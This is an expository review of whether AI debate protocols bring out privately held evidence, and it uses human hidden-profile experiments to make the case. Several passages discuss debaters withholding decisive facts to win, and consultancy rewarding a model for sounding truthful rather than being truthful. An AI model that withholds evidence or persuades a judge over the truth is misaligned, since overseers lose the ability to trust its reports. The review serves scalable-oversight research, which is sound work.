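# Whether AI debate brings out privately held evidence or merely rewards agreement

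## The hidden profile and the two kinds of AI debate

A hidden profile is a group decision task in which the facts everyone knows favour a wrong option, while the facts that would reveal the right one are scattered among the members. The social psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced such tasks in 1985 to study how groups pool what their members know. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, which found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision in these tasks than when every member had all the information.

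AI debate loosely refers to procedures in which language models argue with one another about a question. In one of them, which dates from 2018 and is meant for oversight, a person or a weaker model decides which of two stronger models is right by following their argument. Its success depends partly on whether a fact that one participant holds reaches whoever decides. The hidden profile is a convenient test of this because the experimenter knows in advance which facts have to come out.

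### A worked example

Shared information is the facts that every member of a group holds before discussion begins, and unshared information is the facts that only one member holds. In a hidden profile, the shared information favours a wrong option, and pooling the unshared information reveals the right one. Experimenters compare this with a full profile, in which every member holds all the facts from the start. If a group solves the full profile but fails the hidden one, it can evidently reason about the facts, so the fault must lie in how its members exchanged them. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) adapted the design for AI agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*. As in the original design, nobody tells the participants that their information differs.

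Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, give a small example with three group members and two candidates. Option A has six merits and three defects, and option B has three merits and six defects. All three members know A's defects and B's merits. A's merits and B's defects are unshared, two of each to a member. If every fact counts the same and an option's score is its merits minus its defects, the position is this:

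| Facts considered | A: merits, defects | A's score | B: merits, defects | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared facts only | 0, 3 | −3 | 3, 0 | +3 |
| One member's facts | 2, 3 | −1 | 3, 2 | +1 |
| All facts pooled | 6, 3 | +3 | 3, 6 | −3 |

Each member alone prefers B, so a vote before discussion would be unanimous for the worse option. Adding up the members' scores gives A a total of −3 and B a total of +3, the reverse of the true scores, because the sum counts every shared fact three times. Someone who knew the score of the shared facts, *s*, could correct the sum by subtracting the extra copies. With *n* members, the pooled score is the sum of the individual scores minus (*n* − 1) × *s*, which for A is −3 − 2 × (−3) = +3. But the members of such a group can't make this correction because they don't know which facts are shared.

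Weighting votes by confidence can fail in the same way. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* describes three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All of them know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows one exonerating fact that the others don't. Each person leans towards guilty with some confidence, so the group still convicts, even though its members together know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

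In the A/B example, disclosing one unshared fact does not change anyone's preference, even if everyone hears it and weighs it properly. A member who learns one more merit of A moves A's score from −1 to 0 and still prefers B at +1. To prefer A, a member must learn any three of the eight unshared facts that the other two members hold. An outside judge who starts with only the shared facts needs seven of the twelve unshared facts.

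The example is simple because each fact counts separately. In an evacuation task that Li and colleagues use, one agent knows that the river stands just below the bridge and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together justify closing the bridge, so a score that adds up separate merits and defects can't capture their importance.

### Judged debate

People train AI systems by judging their answers, but some answers are too hard for people to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game to address this problem. Two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning one agent's win is the other's loss, so each agent tries to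 maximise its own chance of winning.

In their example, two debaters argue about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may not have thought of either point, and each debater raised one because they needed it to win.

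The scheme depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, since an equally able opponent will expose anything else. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that could hold in some settings and fail in others. They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge who can run only fast (polynomial-time) checks, and who sees a single agent's answer with its supporting evidence, can settle the problems in the class NP. If the same judge sees a debate with optimal play, it can settle the problems in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be much larger. Debate extends the judge's reach because the debaters' moves alternate, so the winner must have a statement *x* such that,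 for every reply *y*, there is a further answer, and so on. A statement that survives the best available reply would also survive the others, so the judge can follow one line of argument instead of a tree of arguments too large to read.

That result assumes debaters who always find the best reply, and it concerns reasoning about a question both can see in full. Debating whether a coin came up heads isn't useful if the coin stays covered. For questions that rest on a large body of evidence, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of it, on the condition that those parts cannot be lies. Later experimenters met this condition by having software check quotations against a source text.

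In the original game, the agents choose their own answers, which may be the same, and the debates serve as training, after which a system could answer without debating. Experiments usually assign the answers instead and don't use the debates for training. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one, and had them write arguments simultaneously for three rounds before a judge chose. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also tested whether a weaker model can pick the right answer from the exchange, without training the debaters on the outcome. Most of the evidence comes from this form of judged debate, in which two AI debaters argue for opposed answers and a separate, weaker judge decides. Assigning sides makes it harder for debate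 to bring out privately held evidence, because one debater always has a reason to withhold the decisive fact.

### Consultancy

Experimenters need a comparison without an opponent to tell whether the opponent adds anything. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer before the judge. The expert is assigned the correct answer half the time and the incorrect one otherwise, and may write twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge sees about the same amount of text in both protocols. The researchers designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters can't tell true from false, that method rewards a model for sounding truthful.

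This baseline may make debate look better than it is, because a consultant forced to defend an answer it would reject may be a worse adviser than any model would be in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) therefore uses open consultancy, where the model produces its own answer and argues for it. Open consultancy is the harder test for debate, so a margin over it is a different finding from a margin over ordinary consultancy.

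### Discussion to agreement

The other procedure called debate has no judge and no sides. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) asked several copies of a language model the same question and had each answer independently. They then showed each copy the others' answers, told it to use them to update its own, and repeated this step. They usually used three copies and two rounds. In one example, two copies solved a word problem about a chest of gems. One first answered 225 and the other 595, but after two updates both gave the correct answer, 595.

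None of the copies in that exchange gained by winning. Du and colleagues found that the copies almost always converged on one answer, and described them as relatively "agreeable", perhaps because of training on human feedback. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn about their own solutions produced longer debates and better answers. Every copy also had the whole problem. The one that answered 225 had made a mistake in reasoning, and seeing a sound solution was enough to correct it. A hidden profile is different because every member may reason soundly from its own facts and still be wrong.

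Elasky and colleagues draw the same line between debate before a judge and "debate" by discussion and voting, but a protocol can combine features of both. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models work together to find where they disagreed, examine the evidence, and either agree or isolate the crux of their dispute for a non-expert model to judge. This did better than standard debate in their tests. The protocol keeps the judge but removes the contest between debaters. For any result on "debate", it therefore helps to know both who decided and what the participants stood to gain.

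### Two gaps in knowledge

In a debate, the debaters may know things that the judge doesn't, or each debater may know things that the other doesn't. Research on judged debate mostly concerns the first kind of difference, while research on human groups mostly concerns differences among the members who do the talking, as in the A/B example.

The emphasis comes from the original proposal. Irving and colleagues wanted to study agents cleverer than their judge, but such agents were scarce in 2018, so they suggested substituting agents with information that the judge could not see. In their own experiment, both agents saw an image of a handwritten digit and the judge saw only the few pixels they revealed. Michael and colleagues did the equivalent with text. Both debaters read a science-fiction story of about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), and the judge saw only their arguments and short verified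 quotations. Khan and colleagues kept that arrangement, as did *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), and both measured the judge's accuracy on debates between two copies of the same model. Such debaters have the same text and abilities, and neither has information that the other lacks.

In the formal model from *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), both debaters also see the full state of the world. The paper mentions debaters who each make their own partial observation only in a list of possible extensions.

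In the A/B example, suppose two debaters argue for A and B before a judge who knows nothing, and each states every fact that helps its side and no others. If both hold all eighteen facts, the debater for A states A's six merits and B's six defects, and the debater for B states A's three defects and B's three merits. The judge scores A at +3 and B at −3, which is the right result. If each debater instead holds a different half of the unshared facts, the debater for A can state only three merits of A and three defects of B. The debater for B holds the other three of each and won't state them. The judge then scores both options at zero and has no basis for choosing between them. A good record with debaters who share a source is therefore weak evidence about debaters who don't.

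The poor record of human groups also doesn't prove that judged debate will fail. Members of a human group usually want the same outcome and have no assigned sides, and they seldom leave out a fact in order to win. Debaters with opposing incentives could bring out facts that people in a friendly discussion pass over.

### From a private fact to a verdict

A fact that one participant holds can help only if that participant states it, the others take it up, someone weighs it correctly, and it affects the verdict. A failure at any of these steps can lead to the same wrong answer, so the failures can look identical from outside, but they need different remedies.

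Surfacing means stating a privately held fact where the group or the judge can see it. The holder may not realise that the fact matters, or may report a conclusion instead. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, describe one agent that knows which connector a customer ordered and another that knows which connector arrived. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can honestly report only a 50 per cent chance of a match. Exchanging those probabilities gives them no new information, so they need to exchange the connector types to settle the question. Chu and Shen therefore ask separately whether a message's format preserves the needed information and whether the sender picks the relevant evidence. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 per cent of the judging errors, even though the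 debaters had the whole source.

A stated fact can still drop out of the conversation without uptake, which means that others answer it, repeat it or keep it in their later reasoning. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deliberative Illusion* that discussion among AI agents erased up to 72 per cent of the facts critical to an issue, while the agents' positions converged. Reading the full transcript gives a judge some protection against this loss, but a fact buried in a long exchange may influence the judge little more than one that nobody stated.

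Weighing goes wrong when a listener misreads a fact, discounts it, or counts a shared fact again each time somebody repeats it. Chu and Shen isolated a failure of this kind by giving a model a complete table of 1,024 entries and asking it to look up one of them. The model answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and all 25 when it was allowed more reasoning.

The verdict is poor evidence of what happened during the debate. A fact can be passed on accurately without changing the decision, as when one extra merit of A brings a listener only to zero. A decision can also be correct even though facts were lost or false. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted misleading evidence with one agent in a group and scored three things separately. On average, the groups answered 64.7 per cent of questions correctly, but they identified the unreliable source only 14.3 per cent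 of the time and scored 43.1 per cent on reconstructing the true set of facts. Many of the questions didn't involve the corrupted facts.

A judge may also have been right before the debate began. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) treats the judge's initial belief as essential to measuring what the debate contributed. Michael and colleagues had judges state their probabilities at the outset. In 91 per cent of debates, these were between 45 and 55 per cent, so the judges' initial beliefs explain little of their later accuracy.

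## Why discussion favours facts that everyone already has

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, argued that private facts are especially likely to go unsaid, partly because fewer people can mention them, which has nothing to do with anyone's judgement. A fact that four people know has four chances of coming up, compared with one chance for a fact that only one person knows. They tested the consequences on students who met in groups of four to choose a student body president.

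### The student election

Each of the three imaginary candidates had a profile of 16 facts. The researchers used earlier ratings by other students to classify the facts as favourable, unfavourable or neutral. Candidate A had eight favourable facts and four unfavourable ones, while B and C each had four of both. The remaining facts in each profile were neutral. A choice of this kind has no provably right answer, so A was the best candidate only in the sense that the available facts favoured him most.

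The researchers assigned 57 groups to three conditions. In the first, a full profile, all four members read everything. In the other two, each member read ten of the 16 facts about each candidate: eight shared ones and two that nobody else in the group had. In what Stasser and Titus called the consensus condition, the private facts included all eight of A's merits and all four of B's defects, while everybody knew A's defects and B's merits. Scoring merits minus defects, as in the A/B example, gives the following picture:

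| Candidate | Whole profile: merits, defects | Score | What one member read: merits, defects | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 4 | +4 | 2, 4 | −2 |
| B | 4, 4 | 0 | 4, 1 | +3 |
| C | 4, 4 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The conflict condition hid A's merits in the same way, but two members of each group read descriptions that favoured B over C, and the other two read ones that favoured C over B. Stasser and Titus expected this disagreement to make the groups search their information more thoroughly and so discover A's merits.

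The students read their descriptions, privately recorded a preference, handed the descriptions back and wrote down everything they could remember. They then talked, agreed on a candidate, and answered the same questions again. Nobody told them how the facts had been divided, but the instructions warned them that other members might know things they didn't.

| Condition | Members preferring A / B / C before discussion | Groups choosing A / B / C | Members preferring A / B / C afterwards |
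|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 67 / 17 / 17% | 83 / 11 / 6% | 85 / 11 / 4% |
| Consensus | 25 / 61 / 14% | 24 / 71 / 5% | 20 / 75 / 5% |
| Conflict | 21 / 46 / 33% | 12 / 53 / 35% | 17 / 47 / 36% |

When every member had all the facts, 15 of 18 groups chose A, but only 7 of 38 did when the same facts were divided among members. In the consensus condition, discussion even pushed members further towards B. Disagreement didn't bring the hoped-for benefit either. The conflict groups chose A slightly less often than the consensus groups, though the difference was not significant.

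Members' initial preferences were a good predictor of the group's decision. Across all conditions, when at least three of the four members initially preferred the same candidate, that candidate won in 30 of 31 groups. When two members agreed and the others each preferred someone different, the pair's candidate won in 13 of 16. All seven groups that chose A despite scattered information included at least two members who preferred A from the start. In the consensus condition, a quarter of members initially preferred A, so chance alone would put two or more of them together in about 26 per cent of groups, and 24 per cent of groups chose A. Discussion seems to have done very little to uncover A's merits, and the groups that chose correctly seem to have done so mostly because chance gave them members who already preferred A.

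The memory tests fit this reading. In both conditions with scattered facts, members recalled more of the winner's merits after the discussion than before it, though in most groups everyone had already read those merits. They did not recall significantly more of the winner's defects, even though they had most to learn from each other about these. Members with the full profile recalled fewer of the winner's defects afterwards. Stasser and Titus suggest that 48 facts may have been too many to keep in mind, and that discussion made this easier by concentrating on whatever supported the front-runner.

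All of this evidence about what people said is indirect. Cruz (1994), in *Modeling the Sharing and Integration of Information in Group Decision Making Discussions*, points out that Stasser and Titus predicted the outcomes correctly but did not examine the discussions, so they did not test how the discussions produced them.

### Counting the holders

Stasser and Titus described their sampling model in words, and Cruz writes the central step as a formula. Suppose that everyone who holds a fact mentions it with probability *p*, independently of the others. A fact with *n* holders stays hidden only if all *n* of them leave it out, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The probability that it surfaces is therefore

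1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p*, the chance that a member mentions a fact they know, is 0.3, a fact comes up 76 per cent of the time when all four members know it and 30 per cent of the time when only one does. If a decision depends on four private facts that come up independently, the chance of hearing all four is 0.3⁴, or less than 1 per cent. The outside judge in the A/B example, who needs seven of the twelve unshared facts, would hear enough of them in about 4 per cent of discussions.

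In this calculation, each member treats every fact they know the same way, with no preference for shared ones. The gap appears only because some facts are known to more members. So the same gap should appear among AI agents, whatever their psychology, if each mentions only some of the facts it has.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much the students would have needed to share. In the consensus condition, a typical member began with A at −2 and B at +3. The other three members together held six more of A's merits and three more of B's defects. If they mention each of those facts with probability *p*, and the listener gives them all equal weight, A's expected score rises to −2 + 6*p* and B's falls to 3 − 3*p*. A overtakes B only when *p* exceeds 5/9, so members would have to mention more than about 56 per cent of their private facts. At *p* = 0.3, B would still lead by 2.1 to −0.2.

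Getting people to talk more brings out more facts, but it doesn't necessarily make discussion more balanced. If each member of a group of four mentions any given fact they know with probability *p*, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.3 makes both shared facts and facts known to only one member more likely to come up, but it widens the gap between them from 24 percentage points to 46. The gap starts to narrow only once *p* passes about 0.37, and it is still 10 points when members mention nine-tenths of what they know. It disappears only if they mention everything or nothing.

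The model's second source of bias is that people are more likely to remember and mention facts that support their current preference. If members mention a supporting fact with probability 0.4 and an opposing one with probability 0.1, a shared fact in favour of the group's initial choice comes up 87 per cent of the time, and a private fact against it comes up 10 per cent of the time. Cruz notes that in the 1985 design, shared facts agreed with members' preferences and unshared facts conflicted with them. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the failure came from how many members held each fact and how much came from members advocating their preferences.

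In a judged debate between two speakers, if each has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning a fact they know (*p* = 0.3), a fact they both know comes up 51 per cent of the time, against 30 per cent for a private one. The advantage from having more holders is therefore fairly modest, and advocacy is the bigger concern.

In a 1987 follow-up, Stasser and Titus made either 33 or 66 per cent of the information unshared. Cruz considers those results consistent with the sampling model too. In 1989 Stasser, Taylor and Hanna studied the content of discussions, which the original experiment had not examined. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* cites their observations and the model as evidence that face-to-face discussion often fails to spread unshared information.

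### Larger groups

Adding members gives a shared fact more holders but leaves a private fact with one. If *p* stays at 0.3, the gap grows quickly at first and then levels off just below 70 points:

| Group size | Shared fact surfaces | Unshared fact surfaces | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51% | 30% | 21 points |
| 3 | 66% | 30% | 36 points |
| 4 | 76% | 30% | 46 points |
| 6 | 88% | 30% | 58 points |
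| 8 | 94% | 30% | 64 points |

That assumes people in large groups talk as much as people in small ones. If a group of six has the same amount of time as a group of four, each member will probably say less. If *p* falls to 0.2, a shared fact still comes up 74 per cent of the time, but a private fact only 20 per cent. Larger groups also tend to hold more private facts between them, and the group needs to hear all of them to have all the facts.

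Cruz compared groups of four and eight in which either 38 or 67 per cent of the information was shared. Groups of four with 38 per cent shared information decided more accurately than groups of eight or groups with 67 per cent. Huang and Tausczik (2018) report in *Does Group Size Affect Problem Solving Performance in Crowds* that the meta-analysis by Lu and colleagues, the source of the eight-to-one figure for hidden profiles, also found that discussion bias and decision quality get worse as groups grow. They caution that this evidence comes mainly from groups of three or four, with just a few groups of six and ten.

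Their own experiment was much larger, with 836 online workers in 55 groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32. The workers used a discussion forum to choose among four job candidates. Each candidate had six common facts, which went to three-quarters of the group, and two rare facts, which went to one-quarter. More people therefore knew each rare fact in the larger groups, which departs from the usual design and is a useful test of the sampling model. The table's third column applies the formula with *p* = 0.3, and the last gives the average share of members who picked the right candidate.

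| Group size | Holders of each rare fact | Calculated chance that it surfaces | Members who were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 30% | 6% |
| 8 | 2 | 51% | 40% |
| 16 | 4 | 76% | 17% |
| 32 | 8 | 94% | 23% |

Performance improved from four members to eight, as expected from the formula. It then fell in larger groups, significantly between 8 and 16 members, though facts should have surfaced more easily. Huang and Tausczik had suspected that people in larger groups would leave the work to others, but about 90 per cent of members posted something at every group size. They didn't report which facts people posted, so members of the larger groups may have posted fewer of their facts, or the facts may have surfaced and made no difference.

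The forum also kept each worker's list of facts on screen throughout, whereas the students in 1985 had to work from memory. The low scores online suggest that forgetting was not the main problem. This is relevant to AI agents that keep their information in view while they talk.

A more recent experiment found no sign that group size mattered. In *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (2024), groups of three to six people chose among three candidates for a university post, and 23 of the 44 groups in the analysis chose the right one. The successful groups had about 4.6 members on average and the unsuccessful ones about 4.7. Because the range of sizes was narrow, this is only weak evidence against Lu and colleagues' result, but it suggests that the effect of group size is small compared with other differences between groups.

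### When private facts come out

Under the sampling model, shared facts tend to come up earlier than unshared ones. Suppose a group of four goes through its information twice, and on each pass every member mentions each fact they know with probability 0.3. On the first pass, 76 per cent of the shared facts and 30 per cent of the unshared ones come up. By the end of the second, the totals are 94 and 51 per cent. The second pass adds 18 points to the shared total and 21 to the unshared. If the group started with equal numbers of each, unshared facts make up more than half of what is new on the second pass, because most of the shared facts have already come up.

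In an experiment that gave some groups training in decision making, the untrained groups focused on shared information first and turned to unshared information later. Trained groups discussed more of both kinds, and their focus didn't shift over time. Groups brought out information more slowly when the task was more important. A group that settles on an answer early may therefore stop just as its members begin to share new information.

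Cruz offers another explanation for a shift of this kind. Members at first mention only facts that support their preference, but they gradually notice that the conversation is more one-sided than what they know. In Cruz's model, the chance that a message contains a supporting fact starts at 1. At each step, it moves a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards the proportion of shared facts in the members' information. If that fraction is one-tenth, the chance that a message carries an unshared fact rises from zero to 40 per cent after ten steps in a group with 38 per cent shared information, but to only 21 per cent in a group with 67 per cent.

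Both accounts seem to imply that longer discussions should lead to better decisions, but the evidence for that is weak. Cruz predicted this effect but did not find it. In the heart rate experiment, discussions lasted a median of 9.3 minutes in successful groups and 8.2 minutes in unsuccessful ones, but the difference was too uncertain to support a conclusion either way. One likely reason is that groups don't use extra time as the two-pass calculation assumes, and can instead use it to repeat facts or argue about a choice they have more or less made.

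### How large the bias is

The meta-analyses all found that groups spend more of their discussion on shared facts, but their results give different impressions of how serious the problem is. *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, by Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch (2009), combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and about 17,000 people. Twenty-three of the results, from 901 groups, concerned the balance of discussion in hidden-profile tasks. After correction for measurement error, the average correlation between whether a fact was shared and how much attention it got was 0.69. It would have been close to zero if groups had divided their time equally between shared and unshared facts. The correlation varied widely across studies, with the middle 80 per cent of true values estimated to lie between 0.39 and 0.98.

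Part of that variation comes from the type of task. The correlation was 0.62 where the available information could demonstrate the right answer, and 0.86 for matters of judgement, where the group only had to agree, though the second figure is based on only four results. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* had earlier explored this idea with a murder mystery, leading some groups to believe that they had enough evidence to solve the case and others that they didn't. The hypothesis was that people who expect a provable answer are less likely to overlook private clues. That expectation may also help to explain why about half the groups succeeded in the heart rate experiment, compared with 18 per cent in 1985. The later experimenters told participants that only one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, and participants could keep notes for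 the discussion.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that groups share more information when they have less need to. Members shared more when more of them could have reached the right answer alone (a correlation of 0.52, from four results) and when they were more alike (0.22, from nine). They also shared more in structured discussions (0.41, from 13). Examples of structure include telling members to share what they know, reminding them to cover everything before deciding, and using a format that gets everyone to take part. This is encouraging for designers of debate protocols, but groups could share more and still leave private facts unmentioned, as the calculation with different values of *p* illustrates.

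Another meta-analysis, of 45 independent effects from 20 publications, had more encouraging results. Groups still discussed more shared than unshared information, but the difference was smaller than expected. Groups reduced the bias particularly when they had few options and less than 30 minutes to talk. The bias also tended to be smaller in hidden profiles than in tasks where the options were equally attractive.

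These last two findings do not fit the sampling model well. More time should help private facts catch up, and a hidden profile should make the bias worse, because members' preferences there work against the private facts. The time result may not mean much, because experimenters who allow longer discussions may also set harder tasks with more material. The hidden-profile result is harder to explain away. It does not directly contradict the 0.69 correlation, because Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch calculated that from hidden profiles alone, without comparing them with equally attractive options. The two meta-analyses therefore leave little doubt about the direction of the bias, but its size and what makes it better or worse remain quite uncertain.

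The review *Collective Choice, Collaboration, and Communication* (2020) notes that much recent work on collective choice still focuses on hidden profiles.

### From surfacing to decisions

In the sampling model, the main obstacle to a good decision is getting private facts into the discussion. Some of the clearest support comes from Winquist and Larson's *Information pooling* (1998), in which groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The researchers gave all three members the same half of the information and divided the other half evenly among them, so that the right choice wasn't obvious to anyone at the start. The groups talked more about the shared half, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. Consistent with this, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that team performance correlated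 more strongly with the sharing of unique information (0.50) than with openness in communication generally (0.32).

An experiment from 1990 is harder to reconcile with the model. Boster, Hale and Mongeau repeated the full-profile and consensus conditions of the student election, but their groups chose between two applicants for an assistant professorship, and there were no neutral facts. They also made the task more attractive for some groups, suspecting that Stasser and Titus's students hadn't tried hard. Groups with the less attractive task performed as the 1985 groups had. With the more attractive task, 60 per cent of the groups that started with a biased set of facts reached the right decision. Yet Cruz reports that the two sets of groups were equally likely to bring up the unshared facts, so they reached different conclusions from much the same information.

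Cruz suggests two ways this could have happened. Boster and colleagues recorded whether an unshared fact came up, but not how often people repeated it, so the more motivated groups may have repeated these facts more often. Or the less motivated groups may have heard the same facts and given more weight to those that agreed with what they already thought.

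## Why a fact that is stated may still not change the decision

If a group hears a private fact and still chooses wrongly, its members may have given the fact too little weight. This is hard to test in a live discussion, where what people hear depends on what others choose to say. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) avoided this problem in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm* by replacing the discussion with a transcript. Participants read some of the facts about a set of job candidates and stated a preference. They then read an invented discussion in which the speakers exchanged every fact but reached no decision, rated each fact, and made a choice on their own. Although no facts were withheld and there was no group to give in to, most participants whose first set of facts was misleading still failed to find the best candidate.

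### Facts that fit a preference

Participants rated facts that supported their initial preference as higher in quality than facts against it, and this difference helped explain why they kept their choice. The bias doesn't have to be deliberate. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, suggest that when a fact clashes with someone's belief, it is a sign that one of the two is wrong. People therefore examine the fact more closely and find more weaknesses in it, while they accept facts that fit their beliefs with little checking.

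The 2003 transcript still had traces of a group in it. Whenever a speaker mentioned a shared fact, the others confirmed that they had it too, and most of these facts favoured the wrong candidate. Faulmüller and colleagues separated the two influences by giving students initial facts that favoured candidate A, B or C for a professorship. All the students then read a transcript with the full set of 35 facts, which made A the best choice, but the facts that the speakers confirmed favoured B. Students who began with C therefore had a reason to move to A and a social cue to move to B. Most of them did neither:

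| Initial preference | Finally chose A | Finally chose B | Finally chose C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 8% |
| B | 38% | 58% | 4% |
| C | 23% | 19% | 58% |

The same share of students kept a wrong preference whether or not the speakers' confirmations supported it. The transcript was also hard to use, since about a quarter of the students who started with the right answer gave it up after reading everything.

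In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the transcript with three bulleted lists, one for each member of an imaginary group. Each list favoured B on its own, but the three together favoured A. They also tested real groups of three on the same material.

| Procedure | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individuals read one list, stated a preference, then read the other two | 25% (4 of 16) |
| Individuals read all three lists before choosing | 78% (14 of 18) |
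| Individuals read every fact once, in a single list | 87% (13 of 15) |
| Groups whose members each read one list | 7% (1 of 15) |
| Groups whose members all read the single full list | 100% (5 of 5) |

The important comparison is between the first two rows. Those participants read identical lists, and the main difference was whether they had to choose a candidate after the first one. The samples are small, and the first list was also labelled "your information" in one condition and a colleague's in the other. People tend to rate their own information more highly, so the label may have contributed.

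Faulmüller and colleagues used the 25 per cent figure to calculate how often groups of three would choose correctly if their members shared everything perfectly. If the majority decides, at least two members have to be right, which happens with probability 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16 per cent. If a single member who finds the answer can always persuade the others, the probability is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58 per cent. The real groups' 7 per cent was significantly below 58 per cent but not significantly below 16 per cent. So biased weighing could explain nearly all of the failure or somewhat less than half of it, depending on how groups turn opinions into a decision.

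Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, also found that groups sometimes fail to solve hidden profiles even without any harmful group process. Where the discussion was at fault, they blamed how little information groups pooled in total, rather than a bias towards shared facts.

The strength of the bias in weighing can depend on whether people believe that others agree with them. Rothmund, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Effects of Consensus Information and Task Demonstrability on Preference-Consistent Information Evaluation*, had students choose between two job candidates and then read three further sheets, supposedly from the other people in the room. Nine of the 12 new facts went against whatever the student had chosen. Of the students who heard nothing about the others' preferences, 53 per cent switched to the better candidate, compared with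 56 per cent of those who believed that all the others disagreed with them and 22 per cent of those who believed that most agreed.

The students as a whole showed no significant bias toward rating new facts higher when they fit their preference. The bias appeared mainly among those who thought they were in the majority. It was stronger for facts the students had known from the start, but this evidence is ambiguous, because they may have chosen their candidate because they found those facts convincing.

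### Confirmation and competence

Other group members can vouch for a shared fact, but an unshared fact rests on one person's word. In three experiments reported in *Mutual Enhancement*, Wittenbaum, Hubbell and Zuckerman (1999) found that members also evaluated one another more positively when they mentioned shared information. The effect was related to partners exchanging the same facts, but not to how much they liked each other or how similar they thought their opinions were. People thus earn approval by mentioning what others already know, which gives them a reason to keep doing it. According to the review *The Collective Preference for Shared Information*, leaders, experts and others whom the group already considers capable need this approval less, and they discuss unshared information more.

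In the 1999 experiments, shared facts also tended to agree with people's preferences, so their higher ratings might have had little to do with confirmation. In *Social validation in group decision making*, Mojzisch, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) kept the facts the same and changed only how others reacted to them. Students chose between two roughly equal candidates and then read a transcript in which other speakers said either that they had heard the same fact or that it was new to them.

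When the speakers confirmed new facts that went against a student's favourite, the favourite's lead over the other candidate shrank by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Without confirmation, it grew by 2.1 points. Confirming facts that supported the favourite made no significant difference, presumably because students already accepted them. In a second experiment, students read the transcript one page at a time, and three times as many new facts opposed their choice as supported it. They changed their minds after an average of 2.0 pages if the speakers confirmed the new contrary facts and 2.7 if they didn't. The pattern also held when each participant discussed a case face to face with two of the researchers' confederates.

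The need for a second person to vouch for a fact is particularly unhelpful in a hidden profile. It is greatest for facts that contradict what members think, and usually only one member has such a fact. A document may partly substitute for the second person. Mojzisch and colleagues describe a 1996 experiment by Parks and Cowlin in which unshared facts had more influence on groups that could ask for written records during the discussion.

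Later work suggests that these biases are separate but can reinforce one another. In *Biased evaluation of information during discussion*, Mojzisch, Grouneva and Schulz-Hardt (2010) independently varied whether a fact fitted the reader's preference, whether others confirmed it, and whether the reader had it from the start. Each of these raised the fact's perceived quality. Readers also planned to mention more of the facts that suited them, and those whose ratings were more biased tended to be more biased in what they planned to say. Biased weighing of facts can therefore bias which facts people mention later. In *The Consistency Principle in Interpersonal Communication*, Mojzisch, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2014) extend the idea of mutual enhancement, arguing that group members think better of each other for mentioning facts that confirm each other's preferences.

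### Repetition

People in discussions repeat shared facts more often than unshared ones. Fiedler and colleagues tested whether repetition alone can distort a judgement, with no discussion and no earlier preference to defend. Participants listened to a recording in which three flatmates described four applicants for a room. D was the best applicant and A the worst. The recording repeated some facts in slightly different words, so that anyone who counted statements instead of distinct facts would put B first and C last. A comparison group judged the applicants without the repetitions. Both groups used a scale from 0 to 100.

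| Applicant | Distinct merits, defects | Merits, defects as heard | Rating without repetition | Rating with repetition | Rating with repetition and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 | 5, 5 | 46 | 51 | 47 |
| B | 3, 3 | 7, 3 | 46 | 56 | 60 |
| C | 4, 2 | 4, 6 | 59 | 49 | 52 |
| D | 6, 2 | 6, 4 | 60 | 55 | 55 |

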